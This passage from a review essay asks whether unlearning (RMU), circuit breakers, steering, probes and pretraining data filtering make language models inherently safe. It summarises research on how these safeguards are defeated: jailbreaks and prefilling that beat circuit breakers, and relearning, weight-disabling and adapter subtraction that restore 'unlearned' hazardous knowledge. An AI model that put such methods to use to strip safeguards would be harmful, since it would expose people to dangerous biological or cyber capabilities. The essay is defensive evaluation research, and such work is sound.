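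This loss of precision led to several refinements. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, argued that RMU pushes every part of the model's internal activity, whether or not it relates to the hazardous material. Their method, SRMU, first measures how active each internal feature is on hazardous and on harmless text. It scores each feature by the logarithm of one plus the ratio of its hazardous-text activity to its harmless-text activity, then divides by the highest score so that the top feature gets 1. It also gives each feature a random sign. For hazardous text, each feature's target is the scale times its sign times its score.

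For example, take two features whose average activity is (4, 1) on hazardous text and (1, 4) on harmless text. The ratios are 4 and 0.25, so the scores are 1 and about 0.14. With signs (−, +) and a scale of 10, the target is (−10, 1.4). On hazardous text, training pushes the first feature, which responds mostly to such text, from 4 toward −10, and the second only from 1 toward 1.4. However, SRMU is less selective than its name suggests. It sets the target for an irrelevant feature close to zero instead of at its old value, so training damps that feature on hazardous text.

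With Wikipedia as the harmless text, SRMU did slightly better than RMU, lowering average WMDP accuracy to 27.2% rather than 28.4% with nearly the same MMLU score. Chen and colleagues then drew the harmless text from the same field as the hazardous text, so that the two shared much of their vocabulary. In this harder test, RMU lowered average WMDP accuracy from 54.7% to 44.8%, while SRMU lowered it to 37.7%. SRMU was clearly better, but accuracy was still well above guessing, and the MMLU score had dropped by six points. The model evidently uses many of the same internal components for dangerous and harmless biology.

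### Retraining, steering and probes

Developers can also steer a model, which means altering its internal activity as it runs without changing its weights. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Antidote*, recorded a model's internal states for harmless and harmful prompts and found the direction along which these states varied most. They kept only the entries in that direction with the largest values, about 5% of them, and set the rest to zero. They then added a multiple of the result to the model's state whenever it processed a prompt. For example, adding 5 times a trimmed direction of (0.8, 0) to a state of (3, 4) gives (7, 4). Across nine models, they found that adjusting this small part worked as well as adjusting the whole state.

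The operator can change the steering strength at any moment, so a company can give up some helpfulness for safety without retraining the model, but the operator can also set the strength to zero. This kind of steering adds the same push to every prompt, so it doesn't have to recognise danger. It is still an active control because it needs running equipment, even though it has no sensor. The same was true of the refrigeration at Bhopal, which was no help once operators had shut it off.

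A probe is more obviously an active control. It is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to detect harmful content. Zou and colleagues trained probes on the same data they had used for rerouting. The probes checked every token of an answer, and if they flagged one as harmful, the system stopped and substituted a refusal. The researchers set the sensitivity so that the probes refused about as many harmless requests as the rerouted models did.

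A probe, which is an ordinary detector, achieved most of the reduction in attack success that rerouting did. In five test conditions on Llama-3, average attack success was 32.6% with no added defence, 6.8% with the better of two probes and 3.1% with rerouting. On Mistral-7B, the averages were 80.6%, 14.3% and 11.2%. The comparison slightly favours the probes, because the attackers did not know about them or try to fool them.

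Zou and colleagues define circuit breaking to include techniques that monitor harmful states as well as techniques that redirect them, so a probe counts. But a detector that can be switched off does not remove a hazard. If any of these methods is inherently safe, it must be one that changes the weights.

A change to the weights appears to be at least a passive safeguard. It needs no extra program, adds no computation after training, and can't be turned off with a prompt. It might even be inherent, depending on how the new weights process harmful material.

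### Does the method avoid the hazard?

If the hazard is the ability to produce harmful output, as Zou and colleagues define it, there is a reasonable case that rerouting avoids the hazard. In a discussion of *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from 2024, the note's lead investigator compared refusal to a classifier placed in front of a model, which leaves the harmful ability intact, and said that unlearning and circuit breaking try to interfere with the ability itself. The prefilling results support this view, because rerouting still works when prefilling skips the refusal.

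The evidence for RMU is similar. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to pick the right answers to WMDP questions from an unlearned model's activity, and the probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. They also ran GCG, which searches automatically for a string of characters that breaks a model's defences. It broke the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. However, they tried just one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* compared eight unlearning methods across three model families and found RMU among the robust ones. With another method, ELM, adding Hindi filler text to the question brought accuracy back to 57.3%.

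In the earlier example, rerouting turned (3, 4) into (−4, 3) and brought the loss to zero. But (−4, 3) is (3, 4) rotated by a right angle, so rotating it back recovers the original exactly. Real training makes a much messier change, as the resulting gibberish suggests. Even so, a loss of zero shows only that the activity has moved away from its old direction, and information can survive such a move.

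RMU's loss is harsher in this respect. If it reached zero, every hazardous token would produce the same activity at the chosen layer, so later layers would receive the same input whatever the user had asked. Any facts stored in those later layers' weights would remain, because RMU updates only three layers. Li and colleagues acknowledged that, for this reason, RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

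*TraceRouter++* (2026) argues that a harmful concept can persist or return after a strictly local edit, because behaviours arise along overlapping pathways that cross many layers. Its predecessor, *TraceRouter* (2026), therefore traces how harmful features spread from layer to layer and tries to cut the whole path.

A model can also lose the ability to produce something while keeping the knowledge behind it. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that suppressing a single internal feature associated with French in Google's Gemma 3 largely stopped it from producing French, though the model could still understand the language. The technique differs from rerouting, so the result is only an analogy, but it shows that an edit can largely remove a hazard defined as output without removing one defined as knowledge.

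Zou and colleagues prefilled answers with the opening of a recipe for an illegal drug and tracked the models' representations token by token. In most cases, the edited model's representations diverged sharply from the original's while it was still reading the prefilled words. But when they spelled the drug's name with hyphens, the edited Mistral-7B's representations diverged only after it had started writing. They describe this as a common scenario under attack. In their account, the model starts on harmful content, then switches to meaningless output before it reveals anything useful.

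In the engineers' dispute, this is the strong reactor and not the empty one.

Rerouting therefore fails the first test in its strict form. One could argue for a partial pass, because rerouting reduces the model's ability to produce harmful output in ordinary use and goes deeper than a refusal. The case for a partial pass on knowledge is somewhat stronger for RMU, but it depends on how much effort it takes to recover the knowledge. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that a little training on loosely related text can recover it.

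### Does it work without detecting anything?

Rerouting uses no separate monitor, threshold or list of forbidden words. If the harmful state also does not depend on the attack, as Zou and colleagues argue, the defence is more like a property of the material than an alarm.

But training has to change the model's activity on harmful text while keeping it the same on harmless text. The edited weights must therefore respond differently to the two kinds of text, and the model can only learn the difference from its examples. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), Dang, Hoang and colleagues compare unlearning to planting a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave whenever a certain trigger appears in its input. In their account, methods such as RMU teach a model to associate words from the hazardous text with scrambled activity. Those words become the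 trigger, and the knowledge stays in the model, hidden by the scrambling.

Different behaviour on different subjects cannot alone settle whether a model contains a detector, because real ignorance would produce the same pattern. Someone who has never studied virology also responds differently to questions about viruses and questions about cooking, with no detector involved.

The model's response to hazardous text is better evidence. An ignorant model should guess fluently. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* reports how Zephyr-7B responded, before and after unlearning, when asked which mutation makes influenza resistant to a common antiviral drug. The original model named a mutation, while the unlearned model produced "The" followed by blank lines. Inside the unlearned model, the size of the activations jumped at the layer where RMU had applied its loss. The research note describes RMU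 as injecting "junk" in hazardous contexts and otherwise doing nothing. The researchers suspected that neurons that responded to hazardous text before unlearning still do, but now write noise, although their preliminary checks of this idea were inconclusive.

Dang and colleagues ran a cleaner test of whether an unlearned model lacks knowledge or is reacting to a trigger. They took general-knowledge questions from MMLU and replaced one wrong answer in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the hazardous biology text. A model that had only lost its knowledge of virology should still be able to answer a history question, and the question might even be easier because one option is now obviously wrong. Yet accuracy on these unrelated questions fell by 19.0% for RMU relative to the original model, and by an average of 23.3% across RMU and two close variants.

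Dang and colleagues repaired much of this damage by adding small random noise to the representations of harmless text during training. For RMU and its variants, this recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy on average. They acknowledge that the repair erases no knowledge and only blurs the boundary around the trigger words.

They ran these experiments on unlearning, not circuit breaking, so the trigger argument is weaker for rerouting. But the two methods are closely related, and Zou and colleagues' results on circuit breaking suggest the same thing. They split the harmful text into six categories, trained a separate Llama-3 on each, and tested every model on all six. Protection was strong in the category a model was trained on, but in other categories it depended largely on how close they were to the training examples. Training on cybercrime alone protected against other harms less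 well than training on a broad category of illegal activities. Mistral-7B was better protected in unfamiliar categories, so this dependence varies between models.

Circuit breakers also raise false alarms. In the test on ordinary user requests, they increased Llama-3's refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2%, counting both explicit refusals and replies that had broken down. Removing a hazard, as inherent safety does, would not cause false alarms.

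The harmful state may not be fully independent of the attack. Shen and colleagues plotted the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B and found that, in the deeper layers, the states for disguised harmful prompts lay between those for harmless and plainly harmful ones. The disguise had therefore changed the model's internal activity. But the plots show the states at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so they may still converge as it writes a harmful answer. That would be consistent with the hyphenated drug name delaying the circuit breaker but not defeating it.

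On balance, rerouting and RMU both fail the third test because they detect harmful material, even though the detector has no separate parts. They resemble an automatic sprinkler, in which heat bursts a small glass bulb and releases the water without wiring, a power supply or anyone on duty. The sprinkler is more dependable than an alarm that somebody has to answer, but it still has to sense the fire. An electrical circuit breaker likewise cuts the current when it senses too much, and leaves the supply connected. "Circuit breaker", the name Zou and colleagues chose, describes their method better than "intrinsically safer" does.

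This puts circuit breaking somewhere between passive and active controls. It is always in place and needs no operator, like a passive control, but it can fail to detect what it is meant to stop, as an active control can. A developer who relies on it should therefore keep testing it on kinds of harm that were missing from the training examples.

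## Whether the knowledge is gone or only suppressed

A change passes the second test, "permanent and inseparable", only if undoing it requires bringing the hazard back from outside. Judging this for a language model means comparing the training needed to restore an ability with the training needed to teach it to a model that never had it.

### The never-trained standard

We can call a capability gone if relearning it takes as much training as teaching it to a similar model that never had it, and only suppressed if relearning it takes far less. Suppose a fresh model needs 1,000 training steps to learn some piece of virology. An edited model that also needs about 1,000 has lost it, while one that needs ten has kept nearly all of it. If the model needs 400, the edit has reduced the capability without eliminating it, as engineers do with some hazards.

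Unlearning researchers have a similar ideal. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes the field's gold standard as a model indistinguishable from one retrained on the original data without the unwanted part. Retraining a large language model costs so much that most experiments skip this comparison.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, describe a flaw in earlier evaluations, which counted how many training steps an unlearned model needed to recover the knowledge. If the knowledge returns after 50 steps, we cannot tell from the count alone whether it was hidden or absent. Some methods also aim to slow retraining, so they could score well on a step count with all the knowledge still in place.

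Deeb and Roger proposed a stricter definition, based on information instead of cost. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine that it dated from 1949, and that someone trained a model on that history and then made it unlearn the date. If the unlearning worked, nobody could tell from the final weights which of the two dates the model had once learned. In symbols:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning procedure, Y is the true answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. The definition only makes sense for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

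The two standards can give different results. A method that left a trace of the knowledge too faint for anyone to exploit would fail Deeb and Roger's definition but pass the cost standard. A method that locked the knowledge away and made retraining very expensive would also pass the cost standard, although all the knowledge would still be there. The cost standard is therefore more lenient, and there is little basis for claiming that a method that fails it has removed anything.

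### Three grades of forgetting

In their survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (July 2026) sort the results of unlearning into three grades. In behavioural suppression, the model no longer produces the material under ordinary prompting, but the knowledge may persist in its weights. In representation-level attenuation, the knowledge is also weaker inside the model, but someone may still recover part of it. In true forgetting, the model behaves like one trained from scratch without the material, and its internal activity holds no trace of the material.

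The survey matches each grade to a type of attacker. Behavioural suppression works against people who can only send prompts and do not try very hard. Attenuation makes the knowledge harder to recover for people who know something about the model's design and how its developers edited it. Only true forgetting gives any protection against people who hold the weights.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that no method they reviewed reliably achieves true forgetting. They focus on methods that adjust the weights through further training, as RMU and circuit breaking do. They also argue that true forgetting is the minimum requirement for hazardous knowledge, because some people who want that knowledge will have access to the weights.

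The grades fit the engineers' categories fairly well. True forgetting would be a first-order measure, since it eliminates the hazard. Attenuation could be a second-order one, provided the reduction lasts. Behavioural suppression leaves the hazard in place and controls it. But attenuation has no threshold, so a method's grade depends on how hard people have tried to recover the knowledge, and a method that looks like attenuation can later turn out to be suppression.

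### What researchers recovered in 2024

Deeb and Roger tested unlearning on language models, mainly Llama-3-8B. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unconnected events, and made the model unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Because the facts are independent, any accuracy above chance on the test facts must come from knowledge that was still in the weights. The test applies the never-trained standard, because a model that had never learned the test facts would still be guessing after the retraining.

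They tried RMU and two other methods, and measured recovery like this:

Recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For knowledge from pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as the unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other abilities. Guessing alone gives a recovery rate above zero. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, a model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 36%, which is still far below 88%.

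Unlearning held up better on random birthdays that Deeb and Roger had just taught the model by fine-tuning. Experiments that teach a model new facts and then remove them may therefore overestimate how well an unlearning method works, which matters for some of the 2026 results.

Łucki and colleagues reached the same conclusion with stronger evidence. The model they tested, Zephyr-7B, scored 64.4% on the WMDP biology questions before unlearning and 29.9% after RMU. They then brought the unlearned model back to 64.7% without changing any weights. Such an intervention could hardly have taught the model the answers to hundreds of questions, so the knowledge must have survived unlearning.

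They also compared unlearning with ordinary refusal training on the same topics. After a little further training on text without the unlearned knowledge, the RMU model scored 61.6% and the refusal-trained model 57.0%. RMU made the answers harder to read from the model's internal activity, but its effect was no more permanent than that of refusal training.

Circuit breaking has had similar trouble. An attack on Zou and colleagues' two models originally succeeded 9.6% and 15.7% of the time. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) strengthened it in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* and got harmful answers from both models every time. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) found that in multi-turn conversations, the circuit-broken Llama-3's representations of harmful answers were closer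 to those of benign text than to those of harmful text.

Neither group retrained the models, so the harmful answers came from the same weights that Zou and colleagues had published. The ability to produce those answers had therefore not been removed. The multi-turn result is less damaging to the original claim, which covered only single turns, but it is what one would expect from a defence that has to recognise harmful material before it can stop it.

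### Restoring features in image models

Several 2026 experiments look inside the edited model instead of only at its answers. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, studied image models. They took a classifier pre-trained on a large collection of pictures, fine-tuned it on two smaller sets, and used 12 methods to make it forget one class from each, birds in one and petrol pumps in the other. They then identified the internal features most specific to the forgotten class and pushed them back up while the model ran:

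Restored value = unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

If a feature had the value 3 in the original model and 0 after unlearning, this sets it to 30.

Eight of the 12 methods produced models that scored 0% on petrol pumps, the forgotten class, and so appeared to have forgotten it completely. Restoration in at least one layer brought each of these models above 80%. One method, which trains the model on random labels, went from 0% to 99.8%.

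However, the restored values come from the original model, multiplied by ten. A high score after restoration shows that the later layers can still use the features, but not that the unlearned model would produce them by itself. This is weaker evidence of retained knowledge than Łucki and colleagues' result.

One of the 12 methods, retraining on the remaining pictures, is supposed to be the ideal, but it also went from 0% to 99.0%. Jang and colleagues attribute this to retraining from the pre-trained checkpoint, which already contained useful features for recognising such things. So a retrained model is a fair standard of comparison only if none of its earlier training contained the material. Developers can best meet that condition by filtering the data before pre-training.

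The clearest exception was a method that resets whole layers, which stayed at 0% in every layer on both sets of pictures. Of the 12 methods, it came closest to removing the knowledge, but it did so by discarding part of the model. It is unclear whether a large language model would still be useful after this.

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, also used image models, comparing eight unlearning methods with models retrained from scratch. They proved that two models with identical outputs can give different outputs after one more training step. For example, suppose a model's output is a feature multiplied by a weight. Model A has feature 1 and weight 2, while model B has feature 2 and weight 1, so both output 2. A training step changes each weight in proportion to its feature. If it adds 0.1 times the feature, A's weight rises to 2.1 and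 its output to 2.1, while B's weight rises to 1.2 and its output to 2.4.

An unlearned model can therefore match a retrained one on every question and still behave differently after further training. In the experiments, methods that did well on the usual metrics often produced models whose features were quite different from those of the retrained models. The larger this difference was, the more the two diverged after more training.

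Dolgova and colleagues also showed that retraining without some of the data can produce features the original model never had, so matching a retrained model may require new learning as well as forgetting. Matching it matters for the edited model's quality. On a flower-recognition task, the retrained models reached 90.3%, while the unlearned ones ranged from 75.5% to 89.7%. But safety doesn't require a match, just as an industrial plant that has eliminated a solvent doesn't also have to resemble the plant it would have been without ever using one. The never-trained standard avoids this difficulty because it uses the comparison model only to measure how much training it takes to learn the knowledge.

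### Relearning in language models

Hu and colleagues showed that training on loosely related text can bring back unlearned material. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested language models and found that similar sentence structure mattered more to this recovery than a shared topic.

Yoon and colleagues used a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. After making Llama-2-7B unlearn ten of the authors, they checked whether further training would bring back those authors' full names. One training set contained other facts about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in much the same words as the test questions. They measured how alike two sentences were by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sentence,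 and subtracting the result from 1, so identical sentences score 1. The set with similar wording scored 0.45 against the test questions, and the set on the same topic scored 0.23.

Across three unlearning methods, training on similarly worded questions recovered more of the unlearned names than training on the same topic did. In one case, training on material about the same authors recovered nothing, while a few training steps on similarly worded questions about other people recovered the names.

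Yoon and colleagues traced this to the opening of the answers, which all began with nearly the same phrase, "The full name of the author is". Unlearning suppressed that phrase more than the names that followed it. When harmless training restored the phrase, the names returned too, because the model had kept much of the information it needed to produce them.

Results from an earlier benchmark had suggested that topic was the main cause. When Yoon and colleagues reran its tests with the same number of training steps for every set of text, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter, even meaningless filler text worked about as well as on-topic text. Their finding may also explain part of Deeb and Roger's result, since the retraining and test questions in that study shared a format. It does not suggest that the knowledge was gone, because a shared format cannot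 supply a missing fact.

It does suggest a remedy. Yoon and colleagues reworded the material in many ways before unlearning it, so that suppressing one phrase would not be enough. With enough unlearning, the names no longer came back in their tests, and the model also kept more of its other knowledge. This is encouraging, but the tests used invented authors that the model had learned about through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger found that tests on knowledge learned this way can overestimate how well an unlearning method works.

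Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, ran a test on a toy language model with 810,496 weights, about a ten-thousandth the size of Llama-3-8B. They trained it to recite a secret sentence, then edited it so that it no longer did. When they trained it on the secret again, it recited the sentence after one step, while the unedited model took two. Edits to other parts of the model took two or three steps to reverse.

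This looks like clear suppression, but the comparison is incomplete. Rupa and Andy don't report how many steps a fresh model needs to learn the secret, and a model this small might learn a single sentence quickly anyway. Without that figure, we can't tell whether the edit fails the never-trained standard. It is also unclear why the unedited model needed any steps, since it could already recite the secret.

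Another test did include a fresh model, and the edit did well in it. After 50 steps of training on text that never mentioned the secret, the edited model's probability of reciting it stayed below 0.3%, and the fresh model's stayed below 1.6%. Training on unrelated text evidently doesn't always bring back the secret, at least when the secret is one sentence in a toy model.

Rupa and Andy also took a model that had memorised nine secrets and trained it to imitate one that had memorised none. The model stopped reciting the secrets, but the training did not remove the traces of them from its internals. A probe could still tell memorised passages from similar ones 92.2% of the time, compared with at most 66.1% for the imitated model.

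Such a trace shows that a model once memorised something, but not that anyone can get it back. In a larger model, Rupa and Andy erased most of the signal that the probe relied on at one layer, and the model still recited the text almost as well as before. The trace and the ability to recite are therefore partly separate. Someone checking whether a company has deleted private data might reasonably care about the trace, but for dangerous knowledge the concern is whether anyone can recover it.

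### "Outsiders can't retrain a closed model"

Li and colleagues made their claim only for closed models, so defenders of unlearning can fairly object that some of these experiments test conditions the claim doesn't cover. Łucki and colleagues assumed access to the weights and internal activity. Schwinn and Geisler say that their own test is unrealistically strong for a closed model and matters mostly for open-weight ones.

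The reply works better for unlearning than for circuit breaking. An ordinary conversation can cause the circuit-breaking failures that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied, so keeping the weights private does not prevent them.

Even when a company keeps an unlearned model's weights closed, outsiders may still be able to train it, since some companies let customers fine-tune their models. Yoon and colleagues point out that such a company can reject data on a forbidden topic, but will find it much harder to spot harmless data that shares the structure of the unlearned material. Training on that data may bring the knowledge back, but rejecting everything suspicious will annoy legitimate customers. The company's own later updates carry a similar risk, even without an attacker.

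A closed model with suppressed knowledge may still be much safer than the same model without the edit. But the suppression lasts mostly because the company controls the weights, and that safeguard fails if someone steals them or the company relaxes its control.

### "Robustness is improving"

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this reply in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They analysed the directions along which language models' internal activity varies. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor components account for the rest. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the dominant components, which are also the ones that retraining most easily changes back.

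Their simplified mathematical model predicts how much of the change along a component retraining will reverse:

Recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−*c*σ²*T*)

Here σ² is the variance along the component, *T* is the number of retraining steps, and *c* is a constant. Suppose *cT* is 0.03. For a dominant component with a variance of 100, recovery is 1 − exp(−3), or about 95%. For a minor component with a variance of 1, it is 1 − exp(−0.03), or about 3%.

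Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the dominant components from the calculation before unlearning, so that training has to act on the minor ones. They call this Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). They tested it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which pushes activity towards a right angle to its original direction, much as rerouting does. They also combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that strips dominant components out of each training update. Following Deeb and Roger's design, they retrained Llama-3.1-8B on four fifths of the unlearned facts and tested it on the rest. Before unlearning, the model scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions and 64.0% on the biology questions.

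| Method | Cybersecurity, after unlearning | Cybersecurity, after retraining | Biology, after unlearning | Biology, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The last row shows a big improvement. In biology, the model scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing even after retraining, and its score on the general MMLU exam hardly changed. Two other model families showed similar gains. If a method held up this well against every attempt to recover the knowledge, there would be a strong case that the removal was permanent.

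However, most of the improvement in the table comes from CIR, and MCU adds a useful amount on top. Without CIR, MCU lowered RMU's cybersecurity score after retraining only from 54.6% to 53.9%.

The larger doubt is whether a failed recovery proves that the knowledge is gone, because Deeb and Roger define success against the best possible attack and any experiment can try only a few. Xiao and colleagues concentrated on retraining and left jailbreaks and the effects of compressing the model for later work. RMU also withstood the first attacks researchers tried, but some of those attacks succeeded once Łucki and colleagues adapted them. Further progress is reasonable to expect, but these scores are too recent to support a claim that the hazard is gone. Retraining removed almost all the effect of the plain version of MLP Breaking, which has the loss most like circuit breaking's.

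### "Reversal only has to be expensive"

Engineers count switching from solvent to water as inherently safer, even though a factory can switch back. So if restoring a dangerous ability took months of expert work, one could argue that the edit was permanent enough to count as inherent safety.

This is right in principle, and the never-trained standard allows for it, but the source of the difficulty matters. The factory has to buy new solvent because it has none. If an attacker needs as much effort as it would take to teach the model the ability from nothing, the edit has done all that anyone could ask of it. If the difficulty comes from working around an obstacle, a better technique can suddenly reduce it, because the knowledge is still in the model.

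An open-weight model also has to be restored only once. Each factory that wants its old solvent back has to convert its own equipment, but a restored model is a file, so once one capable person posts it, everybody else can download it. An edit that would stop 99% of attackers working alone may therefore protect very little if the remaining 1% share their work.

Most of these edits are still easy to reverse. A small amount of unrelated training undid RMU on Zephyr-7B. The combined method in the last row of the table may be the first that is hard to reverse, but nobody has yet compared the effort of reversing it with the effort of teaching the same facts to a model that never had them.

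### Can a merged adapter be inseparable?

Zou and colleagues' adapter starts out separate from Llama-3's own weights, but a developer can later merge the two. An adapter stores a change as the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and merging adds that product to the original weights *W*:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

Before merging, the adapter is a separate file that anyone can delete. Merging adds its values to the model's weights. If one weight was 3.0 and the adapter adds 0.5, the merged file contains only 3.5, with no record of which part came from the model and which from the defence. The change is then inseparable in the everyday sense, because there is no separate part to delete.

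But anyone with the original weights can subtract them from the edited ones to recover the adapter, or use the original model instead. Llama-3's original weights are public. A developer who released only the edited version would avoid this problem and have a better case for calling the change inseparable.

Łucki and colleagues' results suggest that even this case is doubtful. They found that a small share of the weights carried much of each edit's effect, 0.9% for RMU and 2.4% for refusal training. When they disabled those weights in the RMU model, its biology score rose from 29.9% to 54.0%, while its MMLU score fell by less than a point. They did not test merged adapters or circuit breaking. Still, an edit spread through a file can evidently remain separable in practice, because someone can disable most of it and keep a working model.

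The adapter doesn't seem to be the real weakness either. Yoon and colleagues found that relearning worked whether the unlearning had changed all the weights or only an adapter, so how the edit is stored matters less than what it leaves in the model.

California's wording requires the reduction in the hazard to be inseparable "from the material or operation". The biocide in latex paint is thoroughly mixed in, but it is still an add-on because the paint would spoil without it. A smaller tank meets the requirement because nothing can be removed from it to make it hold more. On this reading, a merged adapter is inseparable only if the model would still lack the ability after the adapter was removed. Subtracting the circuit breakers from Zou and colleagues' model leaves the original Llama-3, with the ability intact.

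## Never learning the material in the first place

Developers can filter hazardous text out of the data before training begins. Removing the defence from an edited model restores the dangerous original, but a model trained on filtered data has no such original to restore. Anyone who wants the model to have the knowledge must find the text and train the model on it. Data filtering is therefore the closest developers have come to the inherent safety of a chemical plant that never brings the hazardous chemical on site. It also provides a model that was never trained on the material, which most unlearning experiments lack.

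### Filtering out hazardous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give the fullest public account of the method in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. They aimed to filter out the kind of biology that the WMDP questions cover.

The filter had two stages. First, a language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, and a program searched the whole training set for those terms. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed. The rest went to a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, that distinguished hazardous text from text that merely mentioned a pathogen. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train the model.

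The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught, accepting many false alarms in order to miss very little. It removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase that used more specialised text. The weak filter differed only in the final phase, where it used the classifier and removed 4.96%. All the models were trained on 550 billion tokens, and the filtered ones were trained on some text twice to reach that total.

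O'Brien and colleagues also had to tighten the test, because a model can score 46% on the WMDP biology questions just by choosing the longest answer. They dropped every question that other models could guess from the options alone, which left 868. In a second test of 1,076 questions, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without being shown the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test, and filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

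For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, both alone and combined with latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb a model's internal activity to provoke the unwanted behaviour and then train against it. Both versions did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the questions without options. Someone who could only question these models would have little reason to prefer one defence to another.

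### The worst case

When O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology stayed the same. They then trained the models on the hazardous documents themselves, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the best earlier defences, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training did better than filtering in only one test, which attacked the models' internal activity and scored them with multiple-choice questions.

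The Wikipedia result matters most for inherent safety because it shows that the circuit-broken model still contained the answers. In the worst case, an edited model can do whatever the original could. That is much more than a filtered model can do, because the filtered model learned only from text that passed the filter. Filtering is therefore like installing a smaller tank, while editing is like fitting a better valve to the old one.

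But the limit is less exact than a tank's volume, which an engineer can read off a drawing. Nobody can calculate how much virology a model has pieced together from the documents left in its training data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks give only a lower bound on what the best attacker could get out of the models.

The limit also applies only until somebody adds new material, which takes little computing. The heaviest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates that one such run costs about $50 and that reversing the filter costs less than $100.

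Filtering can still count as inherent safety even if the missing material is easy to add back, just as a factory's switch from solvent to water counts even if solvent is cheap. The material still has to come from outside, so filtering passes the test of permanence that RMU and circuit breaking fail. It also requires no detection once the model is in use. The filter detects the material before the model exists, so no later prompt can evade it.

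Leaving material out of training gives more protection when the material is hard to get. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the bottleneck, because even the fairly harmless WMDP material was expensive to produce and a dangerous collection would need rarer expertise. This argument is good when the knowledge is scattered or secret, but poor when it is already public and well organised.

Maiwald and colleagues' experiments are an example of the second kind. They worked with protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins and could help someone design a dangerous virus. They trained models of up to 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins improved by 0.196 on a correlation scale for the unfiltered models, but by only 0.071 for the filtered ones. On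 other proteins, both improved by about 0.23, so filtering mainly affected predictions about viral proteins.

They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences they had removed, which came from a public database. Every model regained the lost performance. Even the largest needed only 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip, which cost $47 to $79. Larger models took more computing to restore, which is mildly encouraging, but a safeguard that can be undone with public data for less than $80 does little to stop people who try to remove it.

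### Finer filters and active suppression

Hazardous knowledge often sits inside harmless documents, such as a news story that explains in passing how a disease spreads. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights. In one version, they left the medical words in the text but did not train the model to predict them. In the other, they replaced the words with a blank marker.

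They measured the effect by how much training computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. For their largest model, blanking out the words had the same effect as cutting training computation by a factor of more than 7,000, while removing whole documents was equivalent to a cut by a factor of only about 30. Both factors grew with model size, because unfiltered models improve at medicine faster than filtered ones as they grow.

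Rathi and Radford also compared unlearning with the never-trained standard. They applied RMU to an unfiltered model and counted the medical tokens needed to bring it back to its old level. A model trained without the medical words needed 13 times as many. A model trained without the medical documents needed only 1.5 times as many, but it had still been trained on medical passages in other documents. The factor of 13 is therefore the fairer measure of how far RMU falls short of the standard.

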